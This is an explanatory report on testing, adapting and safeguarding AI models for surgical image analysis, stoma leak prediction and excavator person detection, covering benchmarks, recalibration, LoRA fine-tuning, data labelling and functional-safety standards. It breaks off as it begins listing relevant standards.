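Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as the answers arrive, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex simulated cases, in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored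 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, without the specialist teams that would normally handle such difficult cases, and the simulation did not test whether the system would improve patients' outcomes.

*How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well AI models understand surgical images, which combines 11 public datasets from seven kinds of operation. The researchers tested 17 multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, without training them on the tasks. Two were commercial (GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), 12 were general models that anyone can download, and three were built for medicine.

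The main measure for detecting surgical tools was macro-F1. For each tool, F1 combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) with recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each tool, so a rare clip applier counts as much as a common grasper. Suppose 90 of 100 pictures show only a grasper and the other ten show only a clip applier. A model that always predicts "grasper" is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is about 95% for the grasper but zero for the clip applier, which gives a macro-F1 of 47%. With seven tools, a model that always predicts the same tool could score no more than one-seventh, or 14%.

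On tool detection, the best model in the benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 26.1%, compared with 13.5% for always choosing the most common answer. The model was therefore poor at recognising many of the tools, although its score isn't the percentage of tools it found. Every model scored below 5% when it had to name the instrument, its action and the tissue it was acting on together. In recognising the current phase of the operation, all 17 models did worse than always naming the most common phase.

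Accuracy alone can be misleading, as one surgical safety task shows. Before cutting in a gallbladder removal, surgeons should reach the "critical view of safety", a clear view of the duct and artery that meets three criteria. Several models graded these criteria with 71.2% accuracy by giving the most common grade every time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was zero. GPT-4o-mini made the more dangerous error of often marking criteria as met when the human graders had given low scores. Its accuracy was 15.6%, compared with 32.8% for random answers.

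Zhang and colleagues also let 16 of the models search a library of surgical textbooks, guidelines and videos, and use software that outlines objects in a picture. On a set of especially hard cases, 15 of the 16 got better at detecting surgical tools. The best score for recognising actions was still only 27.6%, lower than the 30.0% from always giving the most common answer. The library and software sometimes made results worse. With them, the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini recognised that an instrument was holding tissue fell from 76% to 7%.

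Medical training did not reliably help either. In *GroundedSurg*, Ashraf, Riyaz and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate one described instrument among several, using 612 images from four kinds of surgery. They scored each answer by dividing the area shared by the model's box and the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The four medical models, all fairly small, scored between 0.04 and 0.08. General models ranged from zero to 0.24, and a model designed for visual reasoning scored highest, at 0.34. The 0.24 needs some caution because it belongs to Qwen2.5-VL, and a Qwen2.5-VL model had drafted the descriptions before clinicians checked them. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell to 0.11 when the researchers worded the request differently. A surgeon who phrased a question in an unexpected way could cause a similar drop.

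Microsoft's result involved both a different task and different models, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the task alone. MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). These models are far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, the only OpenAI model in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. *GroundedSurg* included the more recent GPT-5.2, which scored 0.14, so a stronger general model did not by itself solve the problem. Newer models have appeared since, and neither benchmark can show how they would perform.

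Surgical images are still likely to be harder for general models. Zhang and colleagues point out that privacy rules restrict sharing operation videos, the videos need expensive labelling by experts, and surgical practice varies between hospitals. Written medical knowledge is much easier to obtain. Further training on surgical examples can raise scores considerably. A hospital considering a new general model should test it on the surgical task itself, rather than reject it because of the 2026 benchmarks or trust it because of a high diagnostic score.

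### Person detection on working sites

For excavator cameras, the most useful evidence would be miss rates from real sites, separated by the conditions that make people hard to see. Some results exist for different cameras and machines. *Monocular 2D Camera-based Proximity Monitoring for Human-Machine Collision Warning on Construction Sites* (2023) describes a system that warns when workers come too near a machine. Its detector had learned from pictures taken by the front camera of a moving excavator, and the researchers tested the whole system on other views:

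| Test pictures | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.86 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Rear | 0.83 | 0.68 | 32% |
| Left | 0.78 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Right | 0.83 | 0.72 | 28% |
| Front, machine not moving | 0.86 | 0.76 | 24% |
| Front, on a truck | 0.85 | 0.76 | 24% |

The system worked well when moved from the excavator to a truck, but less well when moved from the front to the rear and left. The researchers considered the variation acceptable and attributed most of it to differences in how many workers stood at each distance. If they are right, the miss rate depends on distance, and results would be worse at a site where people mostly stand at the distances where the system misses more of them. The rear result matters most because excavators are particularly likely to hit people when reversing.

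Researchers usually score such systems picture by picture, so these miss rates may differ from the share of people who would get no warning. A camera has many chances to detect someone who walks slowly into view, but if a stack of pipes hides the worker, the camera may miss them in every picture.

Ung and colleagues studied cameras in everyday use on twelve machines, including five excavators, across six construction sites. Some people reported good detection under different conditions, while others reported false alarms, failures to detect people, and sensitivity to conditions. On some machines, mirrors blocked part of the monitored area, or installers struggled to mount the camera high enough. Detection zones did not suit every job, and set-up was harder when signallers regularly had to work near a machine. The researchers recorded these problems through interviews and observation and did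 not measure how often they occurred.

There is little evidence on how posture, occlusion, distance and weather affect detection. Ung and colleagues describe field evidence as limited and note that earlier research mostly measured detection under controlled or experimental conditions. *The Hidden Challenges of AI Cameras*, a marketing page from the sensor company Seen Safety, quotes an unnamed manufacturer's notice that its camera may miss people who carry objects, stand near walls or in groups, or wear clothes that blend into the background. Seen Safety has an interest in making rival cameras look bad, and the notice gives no miss rates, but all of these situations are common on a building site.

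Balfour Beatty also says that no single standard covers everything such cameras need, so two suppliers' figures may come from quite different tests. A contractor cannot look up how much higher than advertised the miss rate will be for a worker crouching in the rain. It should ask the supplier for results broken down by posture, occlusion, distance, light and weather, with the number of people tested in each condition, and run its own tests for any conditions the supplier's results don't cover.

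## Adapting a model to a specialised task

If a model does badly on local cases, a team can look for another one or adapt the one it has. Adapting it can range from rewriting instructions in an afternoon to building a new model from millions of images. The right method depends on what is wrong. A model that ranks patients correctly but predicts twice as many leaks as occur needs a different remedy from one that cannot recognise a surgical instrument. It makes sense to try the methods that take the least work first. Every method needs local cases with known answers so that the team can tell whether the change helped.

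### Better instructions and examples

A general AI model that accepts text can follow new instructions without being changed. The team writes down the task, the permitted answers and the local definitions, and may add a few worked examples. This requires someone who knows the clinical or site rules, perhaps a hundred labelled cases for checking, and no computing beyond running the model. Leak scores and ordinary person detectors don't accept instructions, so the closest option is to change a setting or the input, as Sutjaritvorakul did by making the crane camera zoom in.

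Instructions are enough when the model can already do the task and lacks only local information. For example, a language model that searches discharge letters for past leaks from a surgical join can follow a hospital's rule that an abscess beside the join counts as a leak. Instructions help much less when the model cannot recognise what a picture shows. *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (Poudel, Simon and Linte, 2026) tested three vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. The prompt listed the seven instruments that might appear in frames from robotic prostate operations. One model, LLaVA-1.5, reported all seven in every frame.

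A team should test each added aid separately, because an aid can lower a model's score. In the hard cases that Zhang and colleagues set, the medical model Lingshu-32B scored 45.8% for recognising actions with the outlining software alone, but 26.7% with both the software and the surgical library.

### Recalibration

A model can rank patients well and still give risks that are too high or too low for a particular hospital. Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and leaves the model alone. The usual method works with the logarithm of the odds:

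logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the original risk and p′ the corrected one. The offset a moves every risk up or down. A slope b below 1 pulls the risks closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. Overfitted models tend to give risks that are too extreme, so they usually need a slope below 1. The earlier correction for prevalence, which multiplied every patient's odds by the same factor, is the special case where b is 1.

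Suppose the average predicted risk at a hospital is 10%, but only 5% of patients have a leak. With b at 1, the offset is roughly

a = logit(0.05) − logit(0.10) = −2.94 + 2.20 ≈ −0.75.

A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Adding the offset gives about −2.13, a risk of about 11%.

The offset of −0.75 is an approximation, because it treats every patient as having the average risk. If half the patients had a predicted risk of 2% and half 18%, the average would still be 10%, but the offset would lower it only to 5.2%. The exact offset would then be −0.79, and the patient at 20% would fall to 10.2%. Statistical software avoids the problem by fitting a and b to the individual patients.

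Recalibration requires a statistician, a laptop, and a local record of predictions and outcomes. The number of leaks in that record matters more than the number of patients. If 15 of 300 patients had a leak, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, so the corrected risk for the patient with a predicted risk of 20% could be from about 6.5% to 16%.

As long as b is positive, recalibration never changes the order of the patients, so it cannot improve a poor ranking. It also requires a numerical score. The vision-language models that Poudel and colleagues tested gave names and boxes without confidence scores, so their output could not be recalibrated. If the detector drew no box around a worker, recalibration cannot add one.

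### Fine-tuning part of a model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from the specialised task. For each batch of examples, the training software compares the model's answers with the correct ones, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. Large models have billions of weights, and adjusting all of them takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, trains a small add-on instead. For one layer of a model, it works like this:

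1. The layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W to produce Wx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA freezes them all.
2. The engineer adds two thin tables. A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they hold 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as W.
3. The layer's output becomes Wx + s × BAx, where s is a fixed scaling factor. A condenses the 4,096 input numbers into eight, and B expands those eight into 4,096 corrections.
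4. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.
5. Training adjusts only A and B.
6. Afterwards, the engineer can add s × BA to W permanently, or store A and B in a small file and load it when needed.

The number 8 is the rank. LoRA assumes that the new task needs only a fairly simple change to each layer. A higher rank allows more complicated changes, but it takes more memory and makes it easier for the model to memorise the training examples.

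Teams can also choose which parts of a model to train, and in what order. *MIS-VQA* (2026) describes a surgical model whose developers first trained only the projection layer, which converts image features into a form the language model can use. They then trained that layer together with LoRA weights in the language model.

Poudel and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 8. They trained each vision-language model on 2,324 frames from eight operations, making five passes on a single data-centre graphics processor. They tested each model on 1,125 frames containing 2,861 instruments, taken from five other operations. For comparison, they trained Grounding DINO, a model built only to detect objects.

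| Model | Missed before training | Missed after training | Wrong name after training | Badly placed box after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1,170 (41%) | 329 (11%) | 249 | 140 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2,623 (92%) | 850 (30%) | 54 | 1,576 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1,723 (60%) | 1,033 (36%) | 54 | 1,468 |
| Grounding DINO | 1,365 (48%) | 351 (12%) | 299 | 56 |

Qwen2.5 improved a great deal with a modest amount of data and computing. But an instrument counted as missed only if no box matched it. If wrong names also count as failures, Qwen2.5 still failed on about 20% of instruments after training. Rare instruments also have little effect on the totals. Scissors appeared 1,765 times in the training frames, and the clip applier 64 times. Missing all 38 clip appliers in the test would raise a model's overall miss rate by only 1.3 percentage points. All 13 operations came from one dataset, so the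 study does not show how well the trained models would work at another hospital.

Fine-tuning can cause a model to memorise its training questions. Gao, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on 77,261 questions about surgical and clinical videos. They trained the language part and froze the part that processes images. The model then answered 95% of its multiple-choice training questions correctly, but only 76% of new questions about the same recordings and 71% of questions about other recordings.

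Repeating the old questions would have taught the model little more, so Gao and colleagues generated new ones from the existing labels. They used a mixture of old and new questions for a final round of ordinary training, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model gave eight answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model learns nothing from a question if all eight answers score the same. Only 14% of the old multiple-choice questions produced both right and wrong answers, compared with 28% of the new ones.

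The researchers also corrected a fault in the input. The model merged each pair of neighbouring frames, so it answered questions about a single moment from a blend of two frames. The researchers kept the frame being asked about separate, and doubled its pixel count when the model had to locate something.

With all these changes, the average overlap between the model's boxes and the correct ones was 44.4 out of 100, up from 30.4 for a comparison model given the same amount of ordinary training. For instruments filmed at a hospital that supplied no training data, the overlap rose from 33.9 to 72.5. Much of this second gain probably came from correcting the input rather than from extra training. Blending frames does the most harm when they are far apart in time, and in one of the outside test sets they were one second apart. A team should check what input the model actually receives before training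 it further.

### A small dedicated model

A team that needs just one kind of output may do better with a small model trained for that purpose. For the stoma AI, this could be a statistical model built from registry data, like the Swedish leak score. Building it would take a statistician, surgeons who can suggest plausible predictors, and an ordinary computer. An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per candidate predictor. With ten predictors and a leak rate of 10%, that means 100 leaks, or about 1,000 patients. Statisticians now regard this as a rough minimum.

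On an excavator, a small detector can run on a computer in the cab, which avoids the delay of sending images elsewhere. It needs thousands of labelled images and an engineer who can train and install it. Its main weakness is that it can detect only the categories it was trained on. If the contractor later wants it to distinguish signallers from other workers, someone has to label new examples and retrain it.

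Small models can also supply information to a large one. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgEye*, trained vision modules to find instruments, anatomy, actions, key events and phases. The modules share one frozen image model and have separate LoRA weights for each task. A language model with no surgical training then answers questions from their findings. The researchers compared this system with Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that looks at the pictures itself:

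| Type of question | Qwen3-VL, untrained | Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned | SurgEye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an instrument, action, event or phase | 33.4% | 57.2% | 76.1% |
| Is a given item present? | 50.7% | 65.5% | 76.8% |
| Counts, areas and locations | 33.1% | 49.9% | 56.2% |
| Durations and phase statistics | 20.6% | 46.1% | 78.1% |

The test favours SurgEye somewhat, because Xu and colleagues generated the questions from the same kinds of labels they used to train the modules. The language model is also not given the picture, so it cannot detect bleeding that a module misses or that no module has been trained to find.

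### A foundation model for surgery

A foundation model learns general features from a large body of data, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. Building one takes millions of images, a specialist machine learning team and powerful processors. That can be worthwhile for a company or research group with dozens of surgical tasks and few labels for each. It would make little sense for a hospital that wants only a stoma prediction, which depends mostly on patient records rather than video.

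*A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (Park, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes ZEN, a model trained on 4.3 million frames from more than 4,780 videos of over 21 procedures, including some operations on pigs. The videos came from 14 public datasets and 100 liver operations at the researchers' own hospital in Seoul. The researchers first trained a large image model on the frames without using labels. They then trained ZEN, a smaller model, to reproduce the internal features of both that model and an existing one that links surgical video to narration. The work ran on three high-end processors.

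Across 15 tasks, ZEN averaged 0.603 after full fine-tuning, compared with 0.550 for the next best surgical model. With its weights frozen and only the task-specific parts trained, it averaged 0.579. These averages combine different measures, so they are not percentages of correct answers. ZEN's lead was small on some tasks that matter for safety. For judging the critical view of safety in gallbladder removal, for example, it scored 0.386 and the next best model scored 0.382, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

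Park and colleagues tested ZEN on 15 tasks, using public datasets from several hospitals and data from their own. For each task, they first trained it on other videos from the same dataset. The results therefore suggest that ZEN adapts well to a new hospital that can supply labelled videos, but they are not evidence that it would work at one that supplies none. They compared ZEN with surgical image models and one general image model, but not with commercial chatbots.

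Surg-R1 answers questions about single surgical images and explains its reasoning. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (*Surg-R1*, 2026) built it by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, with LoRA in four stages. The first stage used 2.76 million frames from 23 public datasets. The second used about 41,000 written explanations that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had generated from images and their correct labels, and the third was reinforcement learning. In the fourth, Surg-R1 generated explanations itself and a commercial model handled the cases it got wrong, which brought the total number of explanations to about 320,000.

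The researchers then tested it on 6,145 frames from five hospitals:

| Hospital | Task | Surg-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| West China | Critical view of safety | 92.5% | 80.0% |
| Nanfang | Critical view of safety | 87.4% | 81.6% |
| Strasbourg | Phase of operation | 79.8% | 62.6% |
| Renji | Phase of operation | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Renji | Instrument, action and tissue together | 10.1% | 7.5% |
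| Chinese University of Hong Kong | Action in robotic surgery | 32.9% | 24.8% |

The figures are accuracies, except for the combined task at Renji, which is scored by mean average precision, a summary of precision at different levels of recall. Surg-R1 came first every time, but some of the evidence is limited. Every score for a single criterion at Nanfang is a multiple of 1/29, which suggests a test of only 29 images. If so, Surg-R1 led there by five answers out of 87.

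The Strasbourg hospital may not be a fully independent test of Surg-R1, because the model was trained on Cholec80, a public set of gallbladder operations that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the University of Strasbourg. Surg-R1 named the phase of the operation with 80.9% accuracy on Cholec80 and 79.8% at the Strasbourg hospital, but only 57.7% at Renji, although all three involved gallbladder removal.

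Privacy rules and hospital policies barred Jiang and colleagues from uploading the outside hospitals' images to cloud services, so they compared Surg-R1 with GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro only on public datasets. On Cholec80, GPT-5.1 identified the phase correctly in 49.7% of images and Gemini 3.0 Pro in 52.4%. Surg-R1 had an advantage because it was trained on other videos from the same dataset. A dedicated phase-recognition model that Zhang and colleagues cite reached 92.3% on Cholec80, although the test procedures differed.

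Jiang and colleagues say that surgeons still need to validate the explanations and that generating them slows the model down. GPT-5.1 had the correct answer when it wrote its explanations, so Surg-R1 may also have learned to justify wrong answers convincingly.

### Collecting and labelling the data

Every method except writing better instructions depends heavily on the examples. The stoma AI's examples should come from hospitals with different patients, surgeons and laboratories. For video, the number of separate operations matters more than the number of frames, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Gao and colleagues limited the share of questions from any one recording and did not split any recording between the training and test data.

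Developers often include extra examples of rare events, but this can teach the model that those events are common. In one of Gao and colleagues' datasets, a safety criterion was met in 48% of the training frames but only 4% of the unused ones. When they added new questions, they kept the proportions of answers fixed so that the model would not learn a different rate. A team that adds extra examples of leaks to its training data should then recalibrate the model to the real leak rate.

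The excavator team can plan its footage as a grid. Three types of machine, four sites, four seasons and five postures (standing, walking, bending, crouching and lying) make 240 combinations. Twenty encounters for each would make 4,800, counting one person passing through the view as one encounter, however many frames it fills. The team also needs footage without people, some of it showing the cones, posts and hanging vests that cause false alarms. If some combinations are too dangerous or rare to film, the team should record which ones are missing so that nobody assumes the detector works for them.

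Each team needs written rules for labelling its data. The stoma team should define what counts as a leak and the period over which leaks are counted. The excavator team has to decide whether to label a worker when only a helmet shows above a trench, and whether to label a driver sitting in another vehicle. Its labellers should also record each person's posture, distance and how much of the person is hidden, because the team will later need miss rates for each of these.

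Two people should label a sample independently before they discuss it. Like accuracy, simple agreement can mislead when most cases are negative, so researchers often report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two radiologists read 100 scans and each reports a leak in ten. They agree that six scans show a leak and 86 do not, which is 92% agreement. By chance alone they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.56, which is much less reassuring. Seven of the 11 surgical datasets in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark came with no measure of agreement.

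Disagreement also limits what a test can show. Experts disagreed on at least one criterion in 63% of the frames that Gao and colleagues used to test the critical view of safety. The researchers took the majority answer as correct, so a model marked wrong on such a frame may have given the same answer as an outvoted expert. The team adapting the model should keep every expert's label and check whether the disputed cases need a clearer rule or are truly ambiguous.

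Some labels look like expert judgements but are not. Every frame in the same dataset had a safety label, but experts had rated only 19% of the frames, and the other labels were copied from nearby frames. Gao and colleagues used only the rated frames. They also replaced most of the captions in their sources, because language models had written them and nobody had checked them against the video.

Simulated data has a similar weakness. Software can generate pictures of a worker lying behind an excavator at dusk, which nobody could safely stage next to a moving machine. But the pictures contain only the mud, clothing and camera faults that their designers thought to include. If all the crouching workers in the training data are computer-generated and all the standing ones are real, the detector may learn to recognise computer graphics instead of posture. Simulated pictures can fill gaps in the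 training data, but developers have to measure the detector's miss rate on real ones.

### What adaptation does to earlier test results

A test result applies to the version of the model that was tested. Recalibration preserves the most evidence from earlier tests because it does not change how the model ranks patients or the AUC, but sensitivity and specificity change if the surgeon keeps the same threshold. New instructions can also change results a great deal, as they did when Ashraf and colleagues reworded their request. Fine-tuning can change any answer the model gives.

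An improved total can also hide new errors. Suppose a person detector on an excavator misses 100 of 2,000 people before fine-tuning and 70 afterwards. It may now detect 50 people it used to miss, but miss 20 it used to detect. If most of those 20 are crouching close to the tracks, the site may be more dangerous than before. In Poudel and colleagues' study, training reduced almost every kind of error that Grounding DINO made, but duplicate boxes rose from 2 to 79. The team should therefore run both versions on the same cases and examine each case where the results differ.

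An adapted model must be tested on cases that were not used to adapt it. Gao and colleagues' model would have seemed 95% accurate if tested on the questions it had trained on, but it was 71% accurate on new recordings. A fresh test is needed whether or not a regulator must approve the change.

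## Designing safeguards for the AI's errors

Adapting a model reduces its errors but does not remove them, so the team has to design the rest of the system to contain those that remain. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) gave advice on this in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The two organizations consider a design that tolerates failures preferable to improving the AI alone, and suggest a simple backup that uses no AI, limits on the AI's actions, or several models whose answers the system compares.

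A design for refuelling ships with hydrogen shows how a system can stay safe when its model is wrong. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, use AI to forecast how leaked gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate conventional controller shuts the operation down once the gas reaches 4% of the air, the level at which it can burn. A wrong forecast could leave the operators without early warning, but the shutdown would still work. But the forecast and the shutdown can use the same gas sensors, so a failed sensor could disable both. The researchers tested the forecasts on recorded releases in an open-ended channel, not on a ship.

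### Limits on what the AI may do

A team can often restrict the AI to actions that do little harm when they are wrong. The excavator camera could be allowed to stop the machine, but not to start it or cancel the operator's stop. A false alarm then delays work. If the camera misses a worker, the barriers and the operator still protect that worker as well as they did before, provided the operator keeps looking just as carefully.

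For the stoma AI, a hospital could rule that a low score never overrides its existing reasons for making a stoma, such as a join that leaks when the surgeon tests it with air. The score would then matter only for patients whose treatment the hospital already leaves to the surgeon's judgement. This also limits the benefit, because the AI cannot spare anyone else a needless stoma. ISO and the IEC warn of a similar problem with machine controls, where an AI whose limits are too tight ends up doing whatever the limiter alone would have done.

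On a moving machine, the limit has to allow for momentum. Suppose a self-driving excavator must not swing past 90 degrees, where there is a wall. It turns at 60 degrees a second and takes one second to brake evenly to a halt, covering another 30 degrees. The limiter therefore has to start braking by the 60-degree position. Conventional software can calculate this braking point from the measured speed, whatever path the AI has chosen.

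### Abstaining from unfamiliar cases

Most models give an answer for any input, even one unlike anything in their training data. One safeguard is abstention, where the software withholds its answer when it has too little basis for one. The simplest checks look for missing or impossible values, such as a patient's weight of 700 kg or a camera picture that has not changed for ten seconds.

Software can detect a single out-of-range value more easily than a new combination of ordinary ones. A 34-year-old woman with a body mass index of 41 and a very low tumour may have no counterpart in the training data. According to TR 5469, simple limits on each input are unlikely to find such cases when there are many inputs. Developers can instead measure how far a case lies from the training examples, or train several models and compare their predictions. If three models put the same patient's risk at 3%,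 9% and 22%, the software should probably withhold the prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same records can make the same errors. A model's own confidence is also a poor guide, since classifiers can be confident in wrong answers.

Abstention passes the hard cases to people, so its value depends on how well people handle those cases. Suppose the stoma AI scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a leak, and misses 30 of the leaks. The developers then make it abstain on 100 unusual patients. Twenty of them have a leak, and the AI would have missed 12. Its miss rate on the remaining patients falls from 30% to 22.5% (18 of 80). If surgeons miss eight of the 20 leaks among the unusual patients, the total number of missed leaks falls from 30 to 26. If they miss 14, it rises to 32. The hospital therefore needs to know how often the AI abstains and what happens to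 those patients, as well as the AI's miss rate on the rest.

An abstention must also look different from a negative result. If an overlay vanishes because smoke obscures the view, the surgeon could conclude that there is no nerve. A muddy camera on an excavator should trigger a fault signal, because the operator might take silence to mean that the area is clear.

### Independent checks and common causes of failure

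Redundancy means having a second way to prevent the harm if the first fails. It works best when the two fail for different reasons. Suppose people enter an excavator's danger zone 1,000 times a year, the operator misses 1 in 100 of them, and the camera misses 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, both will miss

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 people a year.

A common cause of failure is something that defeats both at once, such as dust or low sun. Suppose 30% of the operator's ten misses happen in conditions that also blind the camera. The camera is no help with those three people, and it misses 1 in 20 of the other seven:

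3 + (7 × 0.05) = 3.35, or about 3.4 people a year.

That is nearly seven times the first figure. A much better camera that missed only 1 in 100 people in ordinary conditions would hardly help, because the total would still be about 3.1. Adding a radar that missed 1 in 10 people, but worked as well in dust and low sun as in ordinary conditions, would cut the total to about 0.3. A mediocre sensor can therefore help more than a better camera if it has different weaknesses. The radar might add false alarms, though, for example from metal fences.

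The 30% is the most important number in this calculation and the hardest to measure. If it came from three misses out of ten in a single year, the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The total would then be between about one and seven people a year. A contractor should plan for the upper part of that range until it has better data.

Two models can also share weaknesses because of how they were built. TR 5469 recommends varying the development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Software that monitors an AI can share its weaknesses too. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for road vehicles that detects AI failures that produce no error signal, then triggers a safe state. If the monitor relies on the same obscured picture as the AI, it may miss the failure.

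A person who has already seen the AI's answer is not fully independent of it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, modelled how engineers review a hazard analysis written by AI, and argues that they spend much of their effort checking the listed hazards, which leaves less for finding missing ones. The model is theoretical, and Siddique estimated the split of effort rather than measuring it. Still, a surgeon can easily write down a leak estimate before opening the AI's prediction, and that estimate is then a separate piece of evidence.

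Surgeons have other checks that do not depend on the software. A navigation system shows an instrument's position on a scan taken earlier. Before relying on it, a surgeon can touch a known landmark, such as a point on a bone, with the tracked instrument. If the screen shows the tip several millimetres away, the team realigns the system or stops using it. The system can be accurate on bone and still be wrong about the bowel, which can move after the scan. If an overlay marks a tube as the ureter, the surgeon can touch it gently and watch for the wave of contraction that carries urine to the bladder.

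During an operation, a pathologist can check whether tissue contains cancer by freezing a sample, cutting it into thin slices and examining them under a microscope. This often takes around half an hour and covers only the tissue sampled, so it can miss cancer a few millimetres away. It is unsuitable for confirming that a strand is a pelvic nerve, because removing a sample would injure the nerve.

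### Safe states

A safe state is a condition that keeps the hazard under control and that the system can reach and hold. For an excavator, this usually means stopping the tracks, swing and boom. If someone walks behind the stationary machine, it won't hit them, and the contractor loses only time. But a sudden stop can set a hanging load swinging, and a machine that stops on a railway crossing can be hit by a train. If the bucket has pinned someone, rescuers may need to move it. The team should therefore define the safe state for each job.

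A stopped machine is not safe if it can start again unexpectedly. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, Western Australia's mines regulator, describes how two self-driving haul trucks nearly injured the operators sent to recover them. The trucks had stopped after a trailer that provided the mine's wireless network failed. They were still connected, but the control system had placed a protective zone around nearby vehicles that had lost contact, which kept the trucks from moving. Staff mistakenly believed that the trucks themselves had lost contact and could not resume work.

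As the two operators went to board, someone deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. This removed the protective zone, so the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

The trucks had been in "exception" mode, which allows them to resume by themselves, not "suspended" mode. Lights on the trucks showed the mode, but the operators did not notice the lights. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. It also called for better training, more robust networks and a risk assessment wherever staff can override safety controls. Similarly, an excavator that has automatically stopped for a person should not start moving again just because its camera has lost sight of them.

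Switching off an engine can make a machine safe, but stopping an operation partway can leave the patient in danger. If the team stops after cutting the bowel, the patient has an open abdomen, a divided bowel and perhaps a bleeding vessel. When the software stops, the surgeon still has to finish the operation or bring it to a point where the patient is stable. The safe state for an overlay is to disappear with a clear signal, so that the surgeon can continue with ordinary technique. This works only if the surgeon can still do the operation without it. A powered instrument needs more care, because a clamp that opened during a fault could restart the bleeding it was meant to control.

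If the stoma AI fails, the surgeon can decide as they would without it. This decision needs to come before the team closes the abdomen, because adding a stoma later takes another operation. When the risk is unclear, making a stoma is usually easier to undo than leaving one out, although not every stoma is reversed.

### Errors without a fault

Classical functional safety developed around components that break, so the failure rates behind performance levels do not cover errors a model makes while running normally. Engineers can add a second relay to cover for one that fails, but if a model misses a crouching worker in an image, a second copy would miss the worker too. A detector's miss rate can also change between sites where similar stresses would keep a relay's failure rate roughly the same.

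Functional safety standards cover mistakes in design, but their methods rely on a specification detailed enough for engineers to check the software against it. "Detect every person" is not detailed enough. TR 5469 gives the example of a person in a wheelchair, whom developers might not think to include. Testing can put statistical bounds on a model's error rate, but the bounds apply only if the test cases are similar enough to the cases that occur in use.

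ISO and the IEC assign AI a usage level, based on how a safety function uses it, and a class, based on how well engineers can verify it. A camera that triggers an excavator's stop belongs to usage level A1, because the AI makes an automatic decision within a safety function. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function, and existing methods of risk reduction are enough. Deep learning usually falls into class II, which requires methods beyond existing standards, or class III, for which no adequate methods were known in 2024.

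The boundaries between levels are open to interpretation. Flehmig and colleagues put their hydrogen forecast at level D because the emergency shutdown is separate. But the forecast is meant to help operators act before the shutdown is needed, and ISO and the IEC's examples of level C include an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. A strict assessor could therefore ask for more evidence about the forecast.

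"Safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, deals with harm that occurs when nothing has broken. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from an incomplete specification or from inadequate performance in some conditions. For example, a camera's specification might omit children, or the camera might be unable to detect people against low sun.

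In a SOTIF analysis, the team looks for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a shortcoming into dangerous behaviour. For the excavator, one might be a worker in grey clothing crouching beside a concrete pipe just before the machine swings. The team can train the detector on more examples, add a different sensor, slow the swing near pipes, or exclude that work from the intended use. It then tests the change. It also has to search for conditions nobody has thought of, for example by recording ordinary work and studying what the detector missed. This search cannot prove that no dangerous condition remains, so the team has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough.

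### Standards and drafts

In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still found no finished standard for using AI in safety-critical systems in general. Three documents matter most for heavy machinery:

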